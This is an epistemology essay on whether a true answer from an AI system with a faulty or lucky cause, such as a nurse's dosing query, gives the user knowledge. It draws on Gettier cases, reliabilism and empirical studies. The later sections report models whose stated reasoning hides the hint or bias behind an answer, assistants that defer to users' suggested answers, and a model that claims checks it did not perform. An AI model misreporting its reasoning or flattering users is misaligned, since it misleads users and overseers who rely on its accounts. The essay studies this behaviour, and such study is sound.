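# Can AI testimony yield knowledge when a true answer has abnormal causes?

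## What is at issue when a true answer has an abnormal cause?

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, is how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. The problem also arises for AI testimony, which here means an AI system's answer that a user believes on the system's word, whether or not it is testimony in the strict sense. False answers are the familiar worry, but true answers raise a separate puzzle when they are true because of a fault or a coincidence.

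Suppose a nurse asks a medical AI system for the maximum daily dose of a drug. The system answers 40 mg, which is correct, and she believes it. She has used the system for a year and has checked dozens of its answers against a printed reference, nearly always finding them right. This time, however, a fault made the system take its figure from the entry for a different drug, whose limit is 80 mg, and an unrelated fault then halved the number. Either fault alone would have produced a wrong answer, 80 mg or 20 mg.

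Does the nurse know that the maximum is 40 mg? Her belief is true, she had good reason to hold it, and nothing on the screen looked unusual. Many people will still feel that she doesn't quite know, but it is hard to say what she lacks.

### Justified true belief and Gettier's objection

Discussions of knowledge usually start from the analysis that a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. Truth is required because nobody can know a falsehood, such as that eighty-four is a prime number (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, 2001). Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to thinking one answer more likely than another. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails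 does not know that it will, even if it does. A justified believer need not have argued for the belief, or be able to, as long as the belief rests on good support.

How widely philosophers ever accepted this analysis is less clear than textbooks suggest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, most epistemologists before 1963 endorsed it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was mainly critics who spelled the analysis out, and its standing as the traditional view is partly a convenient fiction.

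In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, the best-known attack on the view that knowledge is justified true belief, Gettier (1963) argued that a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who is justified in believing P and correctly deduces Q from it is also justified in believing Q. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is justified and true, but he doesn't know the facts that make it true.

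Cases of this kind are much older than Gettier's paper. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who walk towards a mirage and find real water there, under a rock. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, from his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, is probably the simplest case. In the version on the Cambridge University Press blog, a person walks past a wall clock that shows 9:12 and correctly believes that it is 9:12. But the clock stopped some time ago with its hands in that position, and the person happened to look at the right minute. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell called this the stock example of a true belief that is not knowledge.

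Russell was arguing only that true belief is not enough for knowledge, and he did not mention justification. The clock becomes a Gettier case if we add that the passer-by had good reason to trust it, for example because it had kept perfect time for years. It then closely resembles the nurse's situation, because she also relied on an instrument with a good record at a time when it was not working as she supposed.

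Another version, in *Conocimiento, verdad y evidencia*, the Spanish translation of a 1965 paper, involves a speaker. Lehrer (2021) imagines two men, Mr Nogot and Mr Havit, coming into his office. Lehrer has just seen Nogot get out of a Ford. Nogot, whom he knows as an honest and reliable friend, says that he has just bought the car and shows a certificate to prove it. So Lehrer believes that Nogot owns a Ford, and infers that someone in his office owns one. But Nogot has deceived him and owns no Ford. Havit does own one, although Lehrer has no evidence of it. Lehrer's belief that someone in his office owns a Ford is therefore true and fully justified, but it isn't knowledge, because it is true only because of Havit's car, and all his evidence is about Nogot.

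### Bad luck cancelled by good luck

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, found that such cases share a pattern in which an accident of good luck cancels an accident of bad luck that would normally have left the person with a false belief. It is bad luck for Lehrer that a friend he has every reason to trust lies to him about a car, and good luck that the other man in the room happens to own a Ford. The passer-by is unlucky that the clock has stopped, but lucky to look up at the minute it shows. For the nurse, both accidents happen inside the machine, where she cannot see them. The wrong entry would have given her a false belief, but halving the number gave her a true one.

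Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing cases that fit the pattern. It starts with a belief that has as much justification as knowledge requires but is false through bad luck. It then adds another accident, unconnected with the justification, that makes the belief true. In one of her examples, Dr Jones has a patient with every symptom of virus X and very high levels of antibodies against it. No other known virus fits, so she concludes that he has virus X. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the patient's unusual biochemistry has kept his antibodies high since an old infection. Dr Jones's belief is still true, because he has also just caught virus X, but too recently for the new infection to have caused any of the symptoms or antibodies she relied on.

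An obvious repair is to require that knowledge not rest on any falsehood. Lehrer relied on the false belief that Nogot owned a Ford, and the nurse presumably took for granted that the system had looked up the right drug. Lehrer rejected this requirement as too strict. If he had equally good evidence that Havit owned a Ford, and based his belief on the evidence about both men, he would know that someone in the office owned one, even though one of his grounds was false. The case of Dr Jones suggests that the requirement is also too weak, since all her evidence is true.

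Zagzebski concluded more generally that whatever we add to true belief, if it is closely connected to truth without guaranteeing it, someone can construct a case in which the connection fails and the belief is true only by accident. If we required a guarantee, Pritchard (2015) points out in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, we would probably have no inductive knowledge, the kind that goes beyond what our evidence strictly proves. A nurse would also be unable to learn a dose from any source capable of error, including her colleagues and the printed reference. Philosophers have proposed many other solutions since 1963, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that any of them has succeeded.

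### Luck in the evidence and luck in the truth

Luck does not always rule out knowledge. The sole survivor of a plane crash is lucky to be alive, but she knows that she survived. So we need to say which kind of luck rules out knowledge.

Most of the later debate uses Mylan Engel's distinction between two kinds of luck, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A person has *evidential* luck when she is lucky to have her evidence but, given that evidence, her belief is not true by luck. She has *veritic* luck when, given her evidence, her belief is true only by luck. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller clearly sees the face of the bank's president. The teller was lucky to be looking up, but she knows who the robber is. Smith and Lehrer have veritic luck, and Engel held that only this kind is incompatible with knowledge.

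Pritchard explains that the teller's luck is harmless because knowledge depends on the risk of error that comes with the basis on which a person actually believes something. The person may have got that basis by luck, but a clear view of a familiar face would not easily mislead anyone. By contrast, someone who reads the time off a stopped clock could very easily have formed a false belief by doing the same thing a few minutes later.

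Hamid Vahid disagreed in part. Suppose Jill reads an accurate newspaper report that the president has been assassinated. Had she turned on the television, as she usually does, she would have seen a fabricated retraction and lost her justification. Engel thinks Jill knows, since she is lucky only in her evidence. Vahid thinks she doesn't, because she could so easily have been unjustified in believing the report. But the teller could just as easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer, so Vahid's position seems to imply that she doesn't know either, which hardly anyone wants to say. Luck in one's evidence therefore usually doesn't prevent knowledge, though some cases are disputed.

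The nurse's luck looks veritic. Even given her evidence, which was the answer on the screen and the system's good record, it was a fluke that this answer was true. But an abnormal cause need not produce this kind of luck. If a fault led the system to a better reference work than it normally uses, and the system then read that work correctly, her position would be more like the teller's. So we cannot tell which kind of luck is present just by finding a fault in the answer's history.

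### Believing what one is told

The nurse relied on testimony for the dose instead of working it out herself. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any telling, spoken or written. People learn most of what they know about history and medicine this way, and even their own date of birth. If testimony could not pass on knowledge, people would know very little. But true testimony can also have an abnormal cause, as when a liar who is mistaken about the facts tries to mislead someone and says something true.

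Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs her own reasons to trust a speaker. The view usually called reductionism, associated with David Hume, holds that she does, and that these reasons can't rest on that speaker's word. They are usually thought to come from experience of how often such reports have matched the facts. The opposing view goes back to Thomas Reid, who held that people are naturally disposed both to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. On this view, a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has a defeater, which is information that removes her justification. Reid's defenders can point to small children, who learn a great deal from adults long before they could assess anyone's track record. Hume's defenders worry that trusting speakers by default would excuse gullibility.

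Reid's default may not extend to machines, since he based it on a claim about human nature. This hardly matters for the nurse, who has checked the system's past answers and has no sign of a fault, so she meets the stricter standard as well as the looser one. Lehrer met both too, since he knew Nogot to be honest and had seen the car. Good independent reasons to trust a source make a false belief less likely, but they don't prevent the double accident.

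If the nurse lacks something, it is probably the right connection between her belief and the truth. Three ideas about that connection dominate the debate: reliability, ability and safety. Reliability is the share of true answers or beliefs that a source or process produces in the relevant circumstances, and reliabilists hold that it distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief. An ability is a stable disposition to get a certain kind of question right in suitable conditions. Greco (2004) holds in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* that a person who knows something has got it right because of her own abilities, not through blind chance. A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false.

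### Three questions that are easily confused

People who ask whether an AI answer "counts as knowledge" may be asking whether the AI system knows it, whether the user knows it, or whether it was reasonable for the user to believe it. These questions can have different answers.

On the three-part analysis, the system can know that the limit is 40 mg only if it has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Even if it doesn't, that wouldn't settle whether the nurse can learn the limit from it, since people learn the time from working clocks, which have no beliefs.

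Ernest Sosa proposed that when a belief depends substantially on someone's report, the informant must know what he is reporting. Lehrer replied with another version of the Ford story. Nogot says that he owns a Ford and thinks he is lying, but he has come to own one without realising it. Havit also says that he owns a Ford, and he knows that he does. Lehrer believes them both and so knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, although part of his belief rests on the word of a man who didn't know. The example is limited because Havit's report could have supported the belief alone, whereas the nurse has only one source.

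Nearly everyone would say that the nurse was reasonable. She would not have been if she had read a notice that morning about errors in the dosing module, even if the figure on her screen were still correct. Having good evidence is not always enough to justify a belief either. Lehrer describes a detective who hears the same man accused by a reliable eyewitness and by an ignorant meddler who is lying. The detective dismisses the eyewitness and believes the meddler. He names the right culprit and has heard adequate evidence, but his belief is not justified because he doesn't base it on that evidence.

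Here, "reasonable" means reasonable from the user's point of view. Some philosophers, such as process reliabilists, use "justified" differently, counting a belief as justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell. On that usage, a hidden fault in the system might make the nurse's belief unjustified, depending on how one describes the process, even though her conduct was blameless. A hospital investigating the incident would be right to clear her of carelessness without first deciding whether she knew the dose.

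## How can an AI system give a true answer for an abnormal reason?

The nurse's true answer came from a double fault, but other abnormal causes could have put the same figure on her screen. Two theories of knowledge that agree about the double fault may disagree about those other causes.

### Five constructed cases

The following five cases are hypothetical. In each, the nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of the same drug, sees "40 mg" and believes it, and 40 mg is correct. She has the same evidence every time, since nothing on the screen looks unusual and the system's answers have been good for a year. The cases differ only in what causes the system to show "40 mg".

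The *cancelling-errors case* is a variant of the nurse's original double fault. A corrupted entry in the system's dose table gives 80 mg, and a momentary fault in unit conversion halves the figure.

In the *lucky-sample case*, the system is a language model with no information about this drug. It assigns a probability of 20% to each of five figures (10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 mg) and happens to draw 40 mg. It has a good record because it has information about most of the other drugs the nurse has looked up.

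In the *shortcut case*, the system infers the dose from the size of the tablet, as it does for every drug, and nothing malfunctions. This method gives the right answer for 90 drugs in 100, including this one. But much of a tablet may be filler, so its size has no proper connection to how much of the drug a patient can safely take.

In the *hidden-helper case*, the system is broken and produces 15 mg. An engineer the nurse has never heard of watches the output and corrects every wrong figure before it reaches her, so he changes 15 mg to 40 mg. She will never see a wrong dose as long as he is watching.

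In the *lucky-source case*, the system normally consults a general drug database that is somewhat out of date. A routing fault sends this one query to a better database, and the system reads the entry there correctly.

Real systems seldom match any of these exactly, but several of the mechanisms are well documented.

### How a language model samples an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

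pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a positive number called the temperature, which the operator chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the response is complete.

Suppose that each of the five doses is a single token and that all other tokens have negligible probability. If all five have the same score, each has a probability of 20% at any temperature, as in the lucky-sample case. If 40 mg scores 2 points higher than the other four, its probability is about 65% at a temperature of 1 and about 93% at a temperature of 0.5. A model can also produce a true answer when a false one has a higher score. If 80 mg had the 2-point lead instead, the model would still produce 40 mg about once in eleven tries at a temperature of 1.

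Operators can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which means always taking the token with the highest score. This makes answers more repeatable but doesn't give the model more information. A model that had no information about the drug might then give the same figure every time because of a tiny difference between the scores, and it would still be an accident if that figure were right.

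Answers can also vary when a model has relevant information. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It does, but the model answered "no" 126 times. Someone who asked once and got "yes" would have a true belief, although the same question would have misled them on most tries. In one wrong response, the model placed both on the right continents but rejected the comparison as meaningless for places so far apart. This differs somewhat from the lucky-sample case, where the model lacks the facts.

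### How a classifier learns a shortcut

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example chest X-rays into "Covid" and "no Covid". Its developers start with a large set of correctly labeled images. The classifier predicts a label for each image, and a training algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce it. After many rounds, the classifier relies on whatever features best separate the two groups. The training does not distinguish signs of the disease from accidents of how people collected the images.

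Developers then test the classifier on images they held back from training. If those images come from the same collections, they contain the same accident, so a classifier that relies on it will get a high score.

The best-known example is a Covid-19 detector that DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, retells it as the story of a hospital that trains a detector on two public datasets. All the Covid-negative X-rays come from a US National Institutes of Health dataset, and all the Covid-positive ones come from a dataset on GitHub. The detector does extremely well in testing, but it can improve its score just by telling the datasets apart. It learns, for instance, that the X-rays in one dataset tend to show more space above the patient's shoulders.

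Two checks reveal the problem. The detector performs worse on X-rays from a new setting, where the old differences between the collections no longer help. An interpretation algorithm, which estimates how much each part of an image affected the output, also highlights irrelevant regions such as the space above the shoulders. Such algorithms give only rough guidance, because they usually don't show how the detector used a highlighted region. The detector also relied only partly on the shortcut, so a doctor looking at one correct diagnosis couldn't tell whether the lungs or the shoulders had determined it. Vandenburgh argues that a detector like this may not give its users knowledge even if it is reliable.

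Newer and more general models have the same weakness. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images from six datasets. Across 13 configurations of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, still 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the options.

One cue was that the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, as it was in 306 questions. When the researchers reworded the options to remove this difference, while keeping the medical content and the right answer, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. The models also chose the reworded wrong options more often (by 9.47 points) and the untouched wrong options slightly less often, which suggests that the wording had influenced their choices and that the questions had not simply become harder.

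The results show that models can get many such questions right without the evidence that the questions are supposed to be about. They don't show that most of the correct answers owed nothing to the image, because a model may use the image when it has one and rely on the text when it doesn't. Relying on the text can also be reasonable, since a patient's age or history is often a good reason for a diagnosis. Sometimes, though, a model's explanation reveals that it answered without the relevant evidence. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that manual audits found correct answers that models had justified by describing features that weren't in the image.

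### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Researchers have checked this reasoning and found many flaws behind correct answers, though the rates depend heavily on the model and on what counts as a flaw.

Small models have the highest rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) analyzed 10,734 responses from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered school mathematics questions, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. Three other AI models scored each written step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani counted the reasoning as flawed if the average was below 0.8. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of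 the correct answers had flawed reasoning. The standard is strict, since one wrong step in four is enough to fail a response even if nothing else depends on that step.

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) relied less on AI judges. It used 150 templates to generate engineering problems and the exact value of every intermediate quantity. Eleven models, including several from 2026, each answered 15 versions of every template, which gave 24,750 responses. A program recomputed the arithmetic it could read in each response. Among responses with correct final answers, it found at least one apparent arithmetic error in 0.6% of those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% on final answers, but 14.3% of its correct responses contained an apparent error.

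An expert reviewed 189 of these slips and confirmed that 171 were real. The comparison between models is less reliable, because a model that shows more arithmetic has more chances to make a slip, and Qwen showed about three times as many readable calculations per response as DeepSeek. The program also can't detect a wrong principle if the arithmetic is correct. In a separate set of responses that engineers had marked by hand, the arithmetic check and an AI judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps behind correct answers. The percentages therefore probably understate how common flawed derivations are.

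In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected AI solutions with right final answers to 112 competition problems, and judges with a background in olympiad mathematics decided whether each proof was valid. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 8%, but it lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Pairs of judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the result for o3. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 between scores for final answers and human grades for the proofs on 40 research-level questions. A right final answer was therefore fairly weak evidence of a good proof.

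None of these figures is the share of correct answers that were true by luck, because a slip may not affect the answer, and a mathematician can see that an answer is right before finding a valid proof. A real counterpart of the cancelling-errors case needs two mistakes that both affect the answer and offset each other. This seems to happen. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the solutions of models from 2024 step by step. One of their categories is a calculation error behind a correct answer, which other errors may have offset. In one such solution, the model gave the sum of the cube root of 4, the cube root of 2 and 1 as roughly 3.318, when it is about 3.847. Errors cancel especially easily in ratios. If the right quantities are 6 and 9 and a model arrives at 4 and 6, the ratio is still two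 thirds, so *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) scores the pair of quantities and the ratio separately.

In Advani's simple opening example, a model is asked for 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and that the answer is 12. It should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. These two mistakes may have combined to produce the right answer, but it seems at least as likely that the model arrived at 12 in some other way and that the written steps had little to do with it.

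### Stated reasoning that leaves out the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought *unfaithful* when it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. The usual test is to plant a hint in the question and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test with 498 multiple-choice questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. Young counted a hint as decisive if the model changed its answer to the one the hint pointed to, which happened 10,276 times.

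According to an AI judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second classification method gave 82.6%. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. People who read only the final response would learn much less, since a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final responses.

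DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the decisive hints in Young's test but only 39% in an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, and Young suggests that this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the test measured only how often models acknowledge hints that lead them to wrong answers. A hint could presumably produce a true answer in the same way, and models may be even less likely to mention it then. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers, on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that holds more widely, a model's written reasoning is least likely to reveal a hidden cause when that cause leads to a true answer.

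Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both or "no" to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. The share of pairs that met the criteria for this bias ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

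A model with such a bias will get one question of the pair right. When asked whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200 and cited the right hemispheres. Its answers to the reversed question suggest that a bias towards "no" partly caused these correct answers. The researchers concede that they haven't established this, because different wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts. But in a median of 18% of the biased pairs, models used the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

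Some reasoning omits the decisive point without giving a false account of it. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model planned a historical timeline for a prompt that contradicted Wilson's real neutrality. In 27 of 30 samples, the reasoning didn't mention how the model would portray Wilson.

A user's own suggestion can have the same effect as a planted hint. Suppose the nurse types "It's 40 mg, isn't it?" and the system agrees only because she suggested it. If she is right, she now has a true belief, but the answer that looks like independent confirmation only repeats her guess. Young cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested.

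In Young's own closest test, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed a particular answer, which was always wrong. The models switched to that answer in 2,034 of 5,976 runs, or about a third, and their reasoning acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9% of those cases. This isn't a good estimate of how often models defer to users, because an expert's opinion is evidence and can be sensible to follow, whereas a nurse asking for a dose has usually offered no evidence. To find out how often agreement produces true answers, researchers would need to suggest correct answers to questions that the models otherwise get wrong.

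### How an agent passes on a tool's error

An AI agent is a system in which a language model can use other programs, called tools, such as a database search or a calculator. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this usually works. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the model's text, labeled as a tool result. The model then continues from the longer text and builds on the result as if it were an observation.

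The label doesn't record where the result came from. An agent that assesses risks, for example, might have a tool called "risk expert" that passes the question to a second language model. If the second model guesses "high risk", the guess enters the text the same way a sensor reading would. Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*, because a weakly supported claim comes to be treated as an observation without any new evidence for it. They propose that software should distinguish between tools that observe the world, tools that compute something from observations, and tools that generate claims, and never treat generated claims as observations.

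But their proposal wouldn't help with a corrupted dose table, because a database search counts as an observing tool. In an agent version of the cancelling-errors case, the search returns 80 mg, the model passes it to the conversion tool as an established fact, and the conversion tool returns 40 mg. The final response states the limit as 40 mg, and the nurse sees no trace of either fault. Romanchuk and Bondar regard semantic laundering as a form of Gettier's problem built into the design of agents. That is only partly right, since a laundered claim that is false isn't a Gettier case. They argue from the design of agents, not from measurements, so we can't learn from their paper how often agents pass on errors.

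Faults in a tool can also come from outside. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who relies on a data feed with a good record. An adversary has secretly taken over the feed and makes it show civilians in front of a building so that she won't fire. By coincidence, civilians really are there. Her belief is justified and true, but she would have had it even if no civilians had been there. The hidden helper also interferes without the user's knowledge, but his interference depends on the facts, because he changes a figure only when it is wrong.

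An agent's sources can also improve its reasoning. When Advani gave the small models passages known to contain the relevant facts, their written reasoning improved, most of all on questions that require combining several facts. This supports treating the lucky-source case separately from the others, since a fault that leads an agent to a better source may also improve its reasoning.

### One-off faults and lasting dispositions

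The nurse's five answers look the same on the day, but they differ in what would happen the next day, once any temporary fault had gone.

| Case | Same question the next day | Questions about other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | 80 mg, from the corrupted entry | Right wherever the table is sound |
| Lucky sample | 40 mg with a probability of 20% | Right where the model has information |
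| Shortcut | 40 mg | Right for 90 drugs in 100 |
| Hidden helper | 40 mg, if the engineer is at work | Always right, on the same condition |
| Lucky source | Whatever the usual database gives | As good as the usual database |

In the cancelling-errors and lucky-source cases, the true answer depends on a one-off fault. In the shortcut case it comes from a lasting disposition of the system, and in the hidden-helper case from a lasting arrangement around the system. In the lucky-sample case, the model's ignorance about this drug is lasting, but the draw that produced 40 mg happened once. If the nurse asked again, she would have an 80% chance of getting a different figure, which would warn her that something was wrong. Asking the same question again would not expose the shortcut, though questions about other drugs eventually might.

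Two faults can also cancel each other every time. Suppose every entry in the table were twice the true limit and the conversion step always halved it. The system would then always be right, and an engineer who examined it might reasonably conclude that someone had designed it that way.

In real systems, flaws that look like one-off slips often recur. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem, to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n above 1. It correctly answered that only n = 1 works. When the researchers generated new responses to problems on which they had confirmed an unsupported jump like this, a jump occurred again 65% of the time, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Advani and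 Young both ran their models at a temperature of zero, so random sampling can't be the main source of the flaws they found.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, in five rounds. A misleading passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1% and made some types of model more likely to give the same wrong answer every time.

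Theories of knowledge treat one-off faults and lasting dispositions differently. For a reliabilist, a one-off fault barely affects a system's overall record, whereas a lasting disposition largely determines it. Ability theorists can easily deny that a one-off fault yields knowledge, because a single coincidence is not an ability. It is harder for them to deny knowledge in the shortcut case, because reading doses off tablet sizes is stable and usually successful, even though it has the wrong connection to the facts. A belief can fail the safety condition through either a temporary or a lasting cause.

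## Is it enough that the AI system is usually right?

The nurse believed the system because it had nearly always been right before. Reliabilists hold that a belief like hers is justified because it came from a source or process that usually gives true answers. On this view, one odd fault may hardly matter as long as the system is still generally reliable.

### Goldman's process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* set out the best-known version, process reliabilism. Goldman wanted to explain justification without using notions such as rationality that already imply it. He started from the idea that a belief's justification depends on what caused it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Arthur has a justified belief from which a further claim follows. He also believes that claim, but only because he hopes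 it is true. This second belief is unjustified, even though he had the materials for a good argument.

Wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalization often lead to false beliefs, while perception, introspection and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process doesn't have to be infallible, but well over half of the beliefs it produces must be true, though he left the exact share vague. For inference, he added that the premises must be justified too, since careful reasoning from bad premises doesn't support a conclusion.

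A dosing system that has answered only three questions, all correctly, has a perfect record but may still be unreliable. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, therefore use William Alston's definition, on which a process is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths across a wide range of the situations we typically encounter.

Goldman used an espresso machine to explain why the process matters even when the answer is true. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, it will probably make you another tomorrow, which you can't expect from a bad machine that made one by luck. By this measure, the nurse loses little when a momentary fault produces one of the answers she gets, because the next answer is about as likely to be true as ever.

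### Why the theory suits opaque systems

Reliabilism is attractive for AI systems mainly because nobody can follow everything they do. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know every part of it that affects whether its result deserves belief. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. A person may have no access to its steps, or may have access to too many steps to check in a realistic time. If justification required such checking, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of most computer simulations.

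Reliabilists don't require a person to understand how a source works before trusting it. People trusted their eyes long before anyone understood optics, and on Goldman's view they were justified because vision was reliable. Vandenburgh adds that the view is practical, because reliability is close to something engineers already measure. If a user believes whatever a model outputs, the chance that a resulting belief is true equals the model's accuracy in the situations where she uses it, which may be much lower than its accuracy on a curated test set.

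Some philosophers think that being usually right isn't enough. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models reliably pass on information whose basis other people established, and that users who rely on them can lose the habit of understanding why a claim is true. That may be a good reason to worry about how people use these systems, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong on the day of the fault, because the nurse doesn't understand why the limit is 40 mg even on days when the system works perfectly.

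### How to tell that an algorithm is reliable

Goldman's theory makes justification depend on reliability but includes no guidance on how to recognize it. Durán and Formanek tried to fill this gap with *computational reliabilism*, which they first developed for simulations. On their account, a person's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computer simulation. This moves the process that has to be reliable from the believer's mind, where Goldman placed it, to the machine.

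Goldman's theory requires only that a process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also made the theory more demanding by requiring researchers who rely on a method of checking a simulation to have reasons for thinking that the method works. Those reasons may rest on further methods, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

They describe four sources of reliability:

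- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that all of them share. In one comparison, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one put the number of people affected 5–10% higher.
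- *A history of successes and failures.* Techniques that have worked in earlier programs lend support to new programs that use them properly.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

A later version, in *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026), also covers machine learning and groups such indicators under technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and theories, and scrutiny by the relevant communities. Together, these indicators justify a person in believing an algorithm's outputs without inspecting its inner workings. That justification is provisional and often limited to particular settings. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with apparent success in the United States, but in South Korea and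 Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

Durán thinks high accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features. Durán takes its score of 0.954 to mean that it was right about 95% of the time, though the score is actually the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still judges it unreliable, because nothing in it connects to any theory or evidence about crime.

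This verdict is plausible, but it isn't clear that a reliabilist can reach it. If the network would go on being right 95% of the time across a wide range of faces, it meets Alston's definition. Durán can answer that it wouldn't, and he does doubt its accuracy would hold for larger and more varied sets of photographs. That is a good reliabilist answer, and it makes scientific grounding useful as evidence of future success. But if he means that a method without scientific grounding could not justify belief however often it succeeded, he is requiring more than reliability. He can't give the reliabilist answer in the shortcut case, because the system will keep giving the right dose for 90 drugs in 100.

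### One fault in a thousand queries

Suppose now that an AI system has all the right indicators. It is right 95% of the time in normal operation. A fault strikes one query in 1,000, and 10% of the answers it gives while faulty are still true. Its overall reliability is

0.999 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.94915

or about 94.9%. In a million queries there will be 949,050 true answers from normal operation and 100 from faulty operation. About one true answer in 9,500 therefore comes from a fault.

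The fault lowers overall reliability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if testers knew that the rate without faults was exactly 95%, they would have to check roughly 260,000 answers to distinguish the drop from chance variation (at twice the standard error). The nurse has checked a few dozen. Yet each of those 100 answers is a candidate Gettier case, and a system that handles ten million queries a day would produce about a thousand such candidates in that time. Some would be harmless, for instance if the fault didn't affect the answer or led the system to a better source.

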